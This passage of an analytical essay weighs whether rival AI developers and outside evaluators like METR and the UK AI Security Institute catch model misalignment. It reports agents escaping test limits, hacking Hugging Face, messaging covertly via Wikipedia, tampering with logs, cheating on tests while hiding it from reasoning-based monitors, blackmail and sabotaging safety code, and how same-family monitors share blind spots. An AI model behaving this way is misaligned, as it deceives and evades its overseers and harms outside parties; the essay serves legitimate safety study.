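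The training examples contained only code, but the model began to misbehave on unrelated subjects, writing that AI should enslave people and giving dangerous advice. About 20% of its answers to a selected set of questions were misaligned, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. It largely disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. The model therefore seemed to be learning from the apparent intention behind the code.

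Two developers then built on the finding. OpenAI identified internal patterns in its models that were linked to the effect, and found that training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour could largely reverse it. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a model could develop similar problems by learning to cheat on the kind of coding tasks the company used in real training. When asked to work on code for safety research, this model tried to sabotage the code in 12% of runs.

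Outsiders made the discovery, but they would have struggled to do that follow-up work, which required access to the internals of leading models and to a developer's own training tasks. A single developer could have done either study, but having two made it more likely that both would get done.

### The incidents of summer 2026

The most serious cases came to light in other ways. Before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they used improvised message boards to help each other with the hacking tests. According to the Center for AI Safety, OpenAI did not learn that the agents had gained administrative privileges until their changes to one of its systems caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI removed the messaging platform, but the agents built another within days.

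METR and another research group, Redwood Research, later investigated. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents found a way to cheat on the hacking test within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it, and also tried to tamper with logs.

After the attack, Anthropic investigated its own models and found that several had reached the internet and hacked into companies during tests. Meta then found that its models had done the same. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) adds that someone had accidentally given Anthropic's models internet access, so they had not broken out of their test environment.

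This may be the best example of rivals helping each other catch misalignment. One company's bad news gave two others a reason to search their own records, and nobody had to test a rival's model.

The UK AI Security Institute also found agents taking unsanctioned actions towards real people and organisations during its hacking tests. Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in one of the institute's tests. Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after that incident and another. No result from the 2025 exchange is known to have had as large an effect.

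According to Forlini (2026), Reuters reported in September that OpenAI's agents had hacked a page on German Wikipedia and used it as a message board, and OpenAI confirmed this.

### Who found what

The table lists these cases and a few others. They include METR's discovery of o3's cheating and a finding by Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, that o3 often claimed to have run code when it had no way to do so. In 2026 an AI agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who maintains a popular programming library after he rejected its code.

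| Failure | Who found it first | Would access to a released model have been enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 attempts blackmail (2025) | Anthropic, its developer | Yes |
| Claude models mislabel transcripts (2026) | Anthropic, with outside researchers | Yes |
| OpenAI model leaves its sandbox to post on GitHub (2026) | OpenAI, its developer | No |
| Anthropic's and Meta's models hack into companies during tests (2026) | Each developer, after OpenAI's case | No |
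| Other companies' models attempt blackmail (2025) | A rival, Anthropic | Yes |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 help with serious crimes in simulations (2025) | A rival, Anthropic, though OpenAI was already working on misuse | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4 schemes more with reasoning on (2025) | A rival, OpenAI | Yes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotages research in a simulation (2026) | A rival, Anthropic, with outside researchers | Yes |
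| o3 cheats on tasks (2025) | Outside evaluator, METR | Yes |
| o3 claims to have run code (2025) | Outside evaluator, Transluce | Yes |
| Claude Mythos 5 takes unauthorised actions in a test (2026) | Outside evaluator, the UK AI Security Institute | Unclear |
| Emergent misalignment (2025) | Nonprofit and university researchers | Yes, with fine-tuning |
| GPT-4o flatters users (2025) | Users, though some of OpenAI's testers had doubts | Yes |
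| Grok praises Hitler (2025) | Users | Yes |
| Agent attacks a programmer who rejected its code (2026) | The programmer | Yes |
| OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face (2026) | Hugging Face, though OpenAI had seen warning signs | Only in part |
| OpenAI's agents use German Wikipedia as a message board (2026) | Unclear; Reuters reported it | Only in part |

Rivals found the failure first in four of the 17 cases, but none of the 17 strictly required a rival. Twelve, including those four, required only access to a released model, so METR or the UK AI Security Institute could have run the same tests.

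The other five cases are from 2026 and involve agents that went beyond the limits of a test or task. Some did real damage. A rival with a public account would have helped least in these cases. The developer's own staff, the victims, or an evaluator running the test noticed the problem.

The count is biased because developers choose which of their discoveries to publish, and if one company privately warned another, nobody else would know. The count also doesn't show how long a fault would have gone unnoticed if the first finder had not looked. Rivals have money, computing power and staff who have seen similar faults in their own models, so they may simply find the same faults sooner than a small nonprofit would.

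The evidence also doesn't show that one developer would do just as well. Gemini 3.1 Pro's behaviour stands out because ten other models didn't do the same thing. An outside evaluator could make that comparison only if competing developers had built the models.

### Why there has been no second exchange

OpenAI and Anthropic considered repeating the exercise, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* (September 2026). The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 summarised the proposed terms in *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*. The agreement would have been legally binding and given each company access to the other's commercial models, but not to unreleased ones. Neither company would have kept the other's data.

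According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026), the two companies' talks reached the contract stage, but they dropped the deal for unknown reasons. The deal would not have covered the unreleased models behind the worst incidents that summer.

Ehsan, who writes for investors, suggests several reasons a company might back out. A competitor would learn where the company's model fails. Testers could also use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation, which is called distillation. The promise not to keep data was probably meant to prevent that.

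Liability is a less obvious problem. If a rival warns a company in writing about a fault and the company releases the model anyway, anyone harmed by that fault can use the warning in court. Elon Musk said the liability in such a case "would be enormous". This would give a company a strong reason to act on a warning, but the company could avoid the risk more simply by never inviting rivals to give one.

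A rival also depends on the goodwill of the company it tests. In the month the 2025 results came out, Anthropic barred OpenAI from using its tools, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. Anthropic accused OpenAI of breaking a rule against using Claude to improve competing products. The ban affected a different team from the one that ran the safety tests. In *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*, Wojciech Zaremba of OpenAI called the two events unrelated, and Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic said he wanted OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access.

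There is no evidence that Anthropic was retaliating. But a company that can cut off a competitor's access could do so in retaliation, which gives the competitor's safety researchers a reason to soften their criticism if they want to keep testing. There is no known case of a company hiding a rival's fault to keep its access, though such a case would be hard to discover.

Outside evaluators have sometimes had much better access than rivals. While OpenAI and Anthropic were testing each other's public models in 2025, OpenAI was giving the UK AI Security Institute unreleased versions of its safeguards, models without guardrails and internal policy documents, according to CyberScoop. That work was about biological misuse, but similar access would help evaluators find misalignment. OpenAI tested only the finished Claude Opus 4, whereas Apollo Research tested an early version before the model's release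 that May and advised Anthropic not to deploy that version because it schemed so readily.

Musk told The Economist that leading companies should have a week or two to review each other's new models before release, so that "competitors can keep each other honest". Fortune reports that he would involve the government only if a company ignored a problem that others had raised. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months", according to Ehsan. OpenAI announced in September that it was working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026).

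Two weeks of early access would be enough to run existing tests, and perhaps to catch something like the GPT-4o update, but it would not help with a model that its developer uses only internally. Ehsan thinks cross-testing almost certainly cannot remain voluntary, because the first company to accept it takes on legal risks that the others avoid. A law could make every developer accept it, but could also give the early access to outside evaluators, who would have no competing product to improve with what they learned.

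## Do rival developers' models fail in different ways?

Rivals help catch faults only if their models or testers differ from the developer's own. Likewise, an AI model that grades tests or monitors other models is a poor check if it makes the same mistakes as the model it is checking.

### Five models that cheated

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, with results for five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The models had to hack into a simulated environment and find a "flag", a hidden sequence of letters and numbers, under rules that limited what they could do. AISI counted any action outside those limits as cheating, whether or not the model intended to deceive anyone. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat.

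An AI monitor reviewed the actions and reasoning in each run. AISI's researchers checked the monitor against examples of cheating they had found by hand. The monitor may still have missed some cases, so the true rates could be higher. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists the rates, and *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports 475 runs per model.

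| Model | Developer | Runs in which it tried to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

When AISI later asked the models about their cheating, they did not reliably admit it, and they called it wrong less than half the time. They often described it as allowed, which may sometimes have been a genuine misunderstanding. Their written reasoning often didn't reveal the cheating either. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of rule-breaking in 40% of its cases. A check that relied only on questioning the models or only on reading their reasoning would have missed some cheating by both companies' models.

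OpenAI's models mostly cheated by attacking other systems and searching the internet for answers, while Anthropic's tended to get around their sandbox's restrictions. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheated, and concluded that training techniques matter a good deal. A company that designs a monitor around the ways its own models cheat might therefore miss methods that a rival knows well. But if the two companies judged their models only against each other's, cheating in about one run in ten would look normal.

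### Twenty-seven programs

Software engineers studied a similar problem in the 1980s. Some hoped to make critical software more reliable by having separate teams write the same program, running all the versions at once and using the majority's answer. The Airbus A310 already used two separately written programs to control its wing slats and flaps. The method works best if the programs fail independently, meaning that a failure in one doesn't make a failure in another more likely.

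Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave students at two American universities the same specification for a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students could not discuss the project with each other. Each of the 27 finished programs had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all of them on the same million inputs and compared their outputs with those of a trusted version.

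Six of the programs never failed, and all but four were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if each had failed independently at its own rate. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Students at both universities had made the same mistakes. For example, several programs had to check whether three points lay on a straight line by measuring the angle between them. More than one student remembered that the angle could be 180 degrees but forgot that it could also be zero.

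About half of the faults affected two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that ordinary testing may remove mistakes that only one programmer makes and leave the ones that many people make. If AI developers' tests have the same effect, a disproportionate share of the faults left in a finished model will be ones that a rival would also miss.

Supporters of the method objected that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs were at least as reliable as those in their critics' experiments, and that a NASA group had since reached the same conclusion with 20 other programs. They also stressed that their result showed only that failures were not independent in this case, not that having several versions was useless.

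A single program failed about 17 times as often as a majority of three. But the published failure rates imply that the ratio would have been more than 600 if the failures had been independent. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) reports average improvements of about 4 and 13 times in two later experiments.

Some pairs of programs can fail together even less often than they would if their failures were independent. Bishop describes two faulty programs that never failed together because one program's errors always produced a 1 and the other's always produced a 0. Later theory showed that developers might achieve something similar on purpose by using methods that are weak on different parts of a problem. Keeping the teams apart is not enough to ensure this.

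Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) ran a similar experiment with AI systems instead of students. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, they gave the same specification to five coding tools running 23 models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The tools made 69 attempts in three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the acceptance tests. Two or more of these programs failed on the same input in 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected by chance.

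Many programs made the same geometrical mistake. They should have calculated the smallest circle containing three points, but they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. Changing the tool made surprisingly little difference. When both programs in a pair failed at least once, they failed on exactly the same inputs in 55% of pairs from different tools and 65% of pairs from the same tool.

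Even so, taking the majority of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. None of the accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed, so comparing any faulty program with one of them would have revealed its mistakes. This is more encouraging for catching faults than the voting results are, because a single disagreement is enough to make someone investigate, even when the correct program would lose a vote.

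### Wrong answers in common

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes that language models make on ordinary questions, using answers recorded by two public leaderboards. One leaderboard covered 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked a wrong answer at random. On the other leaderboard, which covered 349 models and had more answer choices, the figures were 42% and 13%.

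After adjusting for accuracy and some other features, models from the same developer agreed on their mistakes only about 2 percentage points more on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second than models from different developers. So most of the agreement was also present between models from different developers. More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even when they had different developers and designs.

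Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure called CAPA to study this more carefully. Two accurate models will agree often simply because both are right, so CAPA subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly. If their answers were independent, they would agree 52% of the time: 49% when both are right and 3% when both choose the same wrong option. If they actually agree 76% of the time, they exceed chance by 24 percentage points out of a possible 48, so CAPA is 0.24 ÷ 0.48, or 0.5. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than chance predicts, and 1 means they agree completely. The full version also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it treats two models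 that narrowly prefer different answers as nearly alike.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more capable models had more similar mistakes, though not necessarily more mistakes in common. Two independent models that are each right half the time are both wrong on 25% of questions, and each is right on half of the questions the other gets wrong. Two models that are each right 90% of the time are both wrong on at most 10% of questions, but they might get exactly the same questions wrong. A second model may therefore correct fewer of the first's mistakes as both improve.

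This similarity also affects AI judges. When Goel and colleagues asked nine models to mark other models' answers without an answer key, all nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. One of Alibaba's Qwen models marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of those from one of Meta's Llama models, although the Llama model was more accurate. Using another company's model as the judge reduces this bias only if that model differs from the one it is judging.

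Later studies support this. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Averaging three equally good forecasts reduces the variance of the error by only about 15% when the correlation is 0.77, but by more than half when it is 0.2.

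Models may share the failures in these figures because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this by checking how often other models gave the same wrong answers. The 38 models they tested still shared more failures than chance would explain. Tieman and Markou also measured how alike two models' writing was by compressing their answers together, which picks up shared patterns in the order of the text. On a scale where zero is chance, shared failure fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the least similar. How much the answers differed in meaning, considered alone, made almost no difference to shared failure, so models that seem to have varied opinions may still fail together.

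All these studies measure errors, not misalignment, and a model that gives a wrong answer by mistake is different from one that knows the right answer and hides it. The figures therefore cannot simply go into the earlier calculation, in which a shared blind spot covering about 8% of faults cancelled the advantage of having five developers. They are most relevant to AI monitors, which have to get difficult judgements right.

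### Why the models are alike

Companies train their models on much of the same public text and code, so the models can learn the same errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites a study of about 331,000 programs written by nine models. At least 62% of the programs had security weaknesses, and the models made broadly the same mistakes.

After a model's initial training, companies reward it for results, such as code that passes tests. A model that cheats to pass earns the same reward as one that does the work, unless someone notices. Any company that trains this way can teach its models to cheat, even if it never copies a competitor. Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that this link was stronger in models trained further to follow instructions. This suggests that later training adds to what the models already share.

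Methods also spread through publications and staff. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind jointly published a way to train AI systems from people's preferences. One of them, Dario Amodei, later left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic. Another, Jan Leike, moved from DeepMind to OpenAI and then to Anthropic. All three companies adopted versions of the method and inherited its weaknesses, such as a tendency to encourage sycophancy.

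Distillation can make models even more alike, because a "student" model trained to imitate a "teacher" learns the teacher's mistakes as well as its skills. Outsiders may not know that two models are related in this way. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models and did not establish the cause. Someone counting companies would have treated the models as separate checks.

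### Traits that pass through numbers

A student can also pick up things that its training data does not seem to contain. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, explain the basic experiment:

1. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of numbers.
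2. They delete any output that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They train a student model on what remains, without telling it about cats.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal, and it often says cats.

Cloud and colleagues found that misalignment could pass between models in the same way, but that the transfer largely failed when teacher and student came from different base models (the models that pre-training produces). This is good evidence that models built from different base models differ in an important way, even if they answer many questions alike.

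More recent work has weakened the rule without overturning it. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used families of small models whose histories differed in known ways. They compared each student with control students that had learned from a teacher without the preference. In one family, called Pythia, the results were:

| What teacher and student shared | Students with a stronger preference than every control | Median increase among those students |
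|---|---|---|
| The same base model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of the data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Some transfer occurred even between Pythia and a different family. Other researchers got mixed results:

- *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained two students on numbers from a cat-loving Qwen model. A Qwen student named cats in 57–80% of its answers, and a Llama student in a few percent.
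- *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction.
- In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student became better at counting letters after training on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated questions. A student from another family, Nemotron, did not.

Numbers are also an unusually limited way to pass on traits. Tang and colleagues note that two other teams passed preferences between model families through ordinary text, even after filtering it. A model trained on text from a rival company's model could therefore pick up hidden traits, though this happens more easily when the two share a base model.

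### Monitors from the same family

These findings matter most for a developer whose monitors are built from the models they watch. Suppose a single developer's main model has learned to overlook one kind of sabotage. The developer wants a cheap monitor, so it trains a copy of the same base model on the main model's outputs, after removing every example that mentions sabotage. The monitor might still acquire the same tendency, and nobody inspecting the training data would see why. If the base model already had the tendency, the monitor would have had it even before this training.

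The training method also affects how easily one model passes hidden traits to another. In one form of distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for every possible next word. Tang and colleagues found that this passed on preferences more consistently than training on numbers the teacher had generated. A few hundred pieces of text, used repeatedly, produced about 90% of the effect of 20,000. A company has full access to these probabilities for its own models, but its rivals usually don't. Hidden traits may therefore spread more easily between one developer's models than between those of different developers.

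Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is fragile. In their experiments it disappeared when they adjusted all of a model's weights instead of adding a small set of new ones, and it usually weakened when the test instructions differed from the training instructions. Tang's team did produce the effect while adjusting all the weights, but in a very small model. Evidence about a liking for cats also may not apply to helping another model hide sabotage.

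In the 2026 study by Lynch and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview mislabelled another Claude model's transcripts, which is closer to the real problem. This does not require subliminal learning, since the judge may have shared the values it was protecting. Either way, judges from other companies did better. Rival developers therefore have the same problem if each uses only its own models as monitors.

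### Buying variety on purpose

Rival developers' models currently differ in some useful ways, but less than the number of companies suggests. They seem to differ more in how they misbehave than in which questions they get wrong. For example, the two companies' models cheated in different ways, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's secret sabotage in a simulation was unusual. But no company set out to provide this variety, and each has a commercial reason to adopt whatever works for the others.

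A single project could deliberately maintain separate families of models. If it began by merging Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, it would already own three. It could build its main model from one family and its monitors from the other two, and forbid staff from training the monitors on the main model's outputs. Monitors can be smaller than the models they check, so maintaining the other two families need not cost as much as running three frontier developers.

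The project could also check whether the arrangement worked. Ghanem proposes dividing the share of a model's own flaws that its monitor misses by the share it misses of flaws planted by someone else. If a monitor missed 40% of the main model's own flaws but only 10% of planted ones, the ratio would be 4, a sign that the two shared a blind spot. A ratio of 1 would suggest that their blind spots were independent. To calculate the ratio, the project must already know about some of the main model's own flaws, so the ratio is least informative about kinds of misalignment that nobody has discovered.

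Checks that do not learn from data can add a different kind of variety. A program that records every network connection will log an agent reaching the internet whether or not a language model flags it. Ghanem thinks such tools and mathematical proofs can restore independence, but only for the kinds of fault they cover. They would be much better at detecting a broken sandbox than a persuasive lie.

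People also need some separation. Singer and Garzino Demo think varied groups are best at preserving alternatives when divided into partly independent clusters. A project could let its safety teams share confirmed faults immediately but withhold their methods from each other until each team had tested the model.

The single project's managers would be under constant pressure to abandon a second family of models. It would use chips that could otherwise improve their best model, and it would look most wasteful when the monitors had found nothing for a year. A competitor maintains its own models because it sells them. The single project would need a rule reserving computing power for monitors from a separate family, and someone outside its management to enforce it.

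Separate models would also not help if everyone had the same wrong idea of what to look for. Bishop describes teams in England, Norway and Finland that each wrote a program to protect a nuclear reactor. When the researchers tested the programs against one another, every fault they found came from gaps or ambiguities in the specification all three teams had received. The teams had sometimes filled those gaps differently, which exposed several of the faults. A single project that gave all its teams one detailed definition of misalignment would lose this way of finding faults in the definition. It could instead ask some teams to decide for themselves what an unacceptable model would do, and test for that.

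## Could outsiders see into a single developer?

A project that wrote its own definition of misalignment would need outsiders to question that definition. Supporters of a single developer think outside evaluators could do this, along with the other checking that competitors would do. Evaluators have no rival product to sell, so a developer can show them things it would never show a competitor. The best-documented test of this idea is the work that METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has done at Anthropic since 2025.

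### A question about training

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, published in October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues assessed whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage people's work in a way that later contributed to a catastrophe. They judged the risk very low but not negligible. They thought the model probably had no stable dangerous goals and could not reliably carry out complex sabotage without getting caught.

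METR had been reading drafts since August. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how METR staff studied the unredacted report and an internal critique by another Anthropic team, then asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. One was that training had not penalised the model for writing down deceptive plans. A model penalised for this may learn to keep such plans out of its written reasoning and still act on them.

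Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised the report. Anthropic already had the training records, but its staff checked them only after an outsider asked. A competitor could hardly have asked, since the answer depended on confidential details of training.

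METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it trusted some of the evidence less than Anthropic did. For example, Anthropic had tested its auditing methods on models with planted faults. METR thought those faults were so broad and easy to trigger that finding them was only weak evidence that the methods would catch subtler ones.

METR's review was limited too. METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check whether their accounts matched, but had done only one interview by the time it published. It could not verify Anthropic's estimates of the computing power behind each model. The review also appeared five months after Opus 4 came out, too late to affect the release.

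### Low risk, but not because of the safeguards

By August 2026 Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", as the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed, but concedes that they may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

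In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If they are right, there will be less reason for reassurance as the models become more capable.

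Jurkovic and colleagues had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If they were right, anyone who relied on the public report would have trusted the monitoring too much.

Preparing for an outside review can reveal a problem. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for break-ins by its own models and found three cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff later gathered transcripts to share with METR and noticed that the search had missed a set of them. That set contained a fourth case, seven months old. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

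A government evaluator can go further, because it does not need a company's money or permission to publish. The UK AI Security Institute published its report on Claude Mythos 5's unauthorised actions in August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed in October and notes that these actions occurred in 9 of the institute's 43 runs.

### Evidence that readers cannot check

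METR's access has grown quickly. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic is giving six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk staff. Anthropic has also given up the right to block what they publish. It can still require redactions in set categories, such as customer data and details of model architecture, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

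| METR's work | What METR could use | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the 2025 report | Unredacted report, internal critique, written answers, one formal interview | Reviewed the text before publication but changed nothing |
| October 2026 review of the misalignment section | Anthropic's internal report only | Could veto or redact, but did neither |
| November 2026 assessment of research speed | Internal data and interviews | Could redact anything non-public |
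| Team inside the company, from October 2026 | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff use | No veto, and redactions only in set categories |

The November assessment examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which affects how soon a faulty model could help build its successor. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the assessment's main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing information that could help other developers go faster.

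Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) shows why it matters that somebody saw the private material. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just below double and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

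A monopoly would have less reason for this kind of secrecy because it would have no domestic competitors to learn from its publications. But a national project would still want to keep the same details from China, and might guard them more closely than a company does.

### Doubts about the evaluators

The doubts Huo reported about evaluators' independence and their science both apply to METR. The harshest critic of its independence is Gyges (2026), who argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not one. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. METR has about 35 staff, while Anthropic has thousands. It refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which can be worth a great deal. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can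 end METR's access at any time.

METR's published work is the best reply. In its May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) said that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic still widened METR's access that October. This suggests that METR will criticise Anthropic and that Anthropic will tolerate it, although outsiders cannot know what METR may have left out. So far the two have agreed that the overall risk is low, so a better test will come when METR thinks a model is too dangerous to keep using.

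Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Evaluators who work in the company's offices and on its laptops would find the second condition hard to meet.

Even perfectly independent evaluators would lack settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, a gap Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. A model may score well on an alignment test only because it learned in training to do well on such tests. Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, thinks companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to verify. Evaluators should therefore look for new evidence and publish as much of it as they can.

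Cotra gives three reasons for publishing:

- Competitors find it socially and legally hard to share details in private, so they learn mostly from each other's public reports.
- Scientists outside the companies can join the debate, and they have less to gain from speed.
- Other people can judge whether an evaluator did a good job.

With only one developer, the first reason would mostly disappear. The other two would matter more, because readers would have no other company's findings to compare with the evaluator's.

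### Models at work inside the company

Evaluators also have to reach a model early enough. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports a briefing at which Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, said that models inside AI companies have not necessarily gone through much safety testing and that companies have not always deployed internal safeguards. He thought this might have contributed to recent incidents but did not name any.

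The companies' own accounts support part of this. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face and the Claude models that hacked into companies were all running without the usual safeguards. The Claude models lacked the safety monitoring that Anthropic uses on its public versions. But these were hacking tests, in which developers often remove safeguards to find out what a model can do, so they do not show that ordinary internal use is equally unguarded. Anthropic describes several kinds of monitoring for its staff's everyday use of models.

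The rules are less strict than the practice. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a complaint from AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic's "frontier compliance framework" contains nothing binding about internal deployment. Dario Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

This gap would be more serious in a monopoly that sold nothing, because all its models would be internal. It might never release a model, so evaluators would need some other trigger, such as the day most of the project's staff could start using one. Brinsa describes that date as one of the most useful in METR's November assessment.

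### What evaluators would lose under a monopoly

An evaluator that works with several developers can compare their safety practices as well as their models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same month. If three companies recorded everything their agents did and a fourth did not, the fourth would have to explain why. With only one developer, the evaluator could not make that comparison.

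Having several developers also gives evaluators some bargaining power. If Anthropic shut METR out, METR could continue at other companies, and people would know which company had refused. A monopoly could end its evaluators' work on frontier models, and they would know this when deciding how critical to be in their reports.

A government project could also classify what outside evaluators found. Anthropic can hide some evidence, but METR can tell readers that something important is missing. An evaluator with a security clearance might not be allowed to say even that. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he had published without the agency's approval, even though the government conceded for the purposes of the case that the book contained no classified information. Few evaluators would publish a warning without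 approval if they risked a similar penalty.

Outside evaluators rely on a developer's staff to tell them where to look, and in 2025 METR had to ask for volunteers to interview. With only one developer, fewer people would volunteer, because annoying their managers could end their careers in frontier AI.

### What the law could give them

However, a state or treaty could give evaluators powers that no company now grants. During the November assessment, Anthropic was able to decline individual requests from METR. A law could make such refusals an offence and protect an evaluator's funding and right to publish.

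Nuclear inspection is a useful precedent. Under the Additional Protocol, an agreement many countries have signed with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), inspectors can generally get access to a nuclear site on 24 hours' notice. Inspectors already at the site may need to give only two hours' notice to enter another building. An AI inspectorate with similar rights could collect a suspect model's transcripts before anyone had time to alter them.

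Such rights last only as long as governments respect them. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors at the end of 2002 and announced its withdrawal from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty weeks later. Other countries at least learned at once that something was wrong. Inspectors would be much less useful if a project let them stay but hid its newest model from them.

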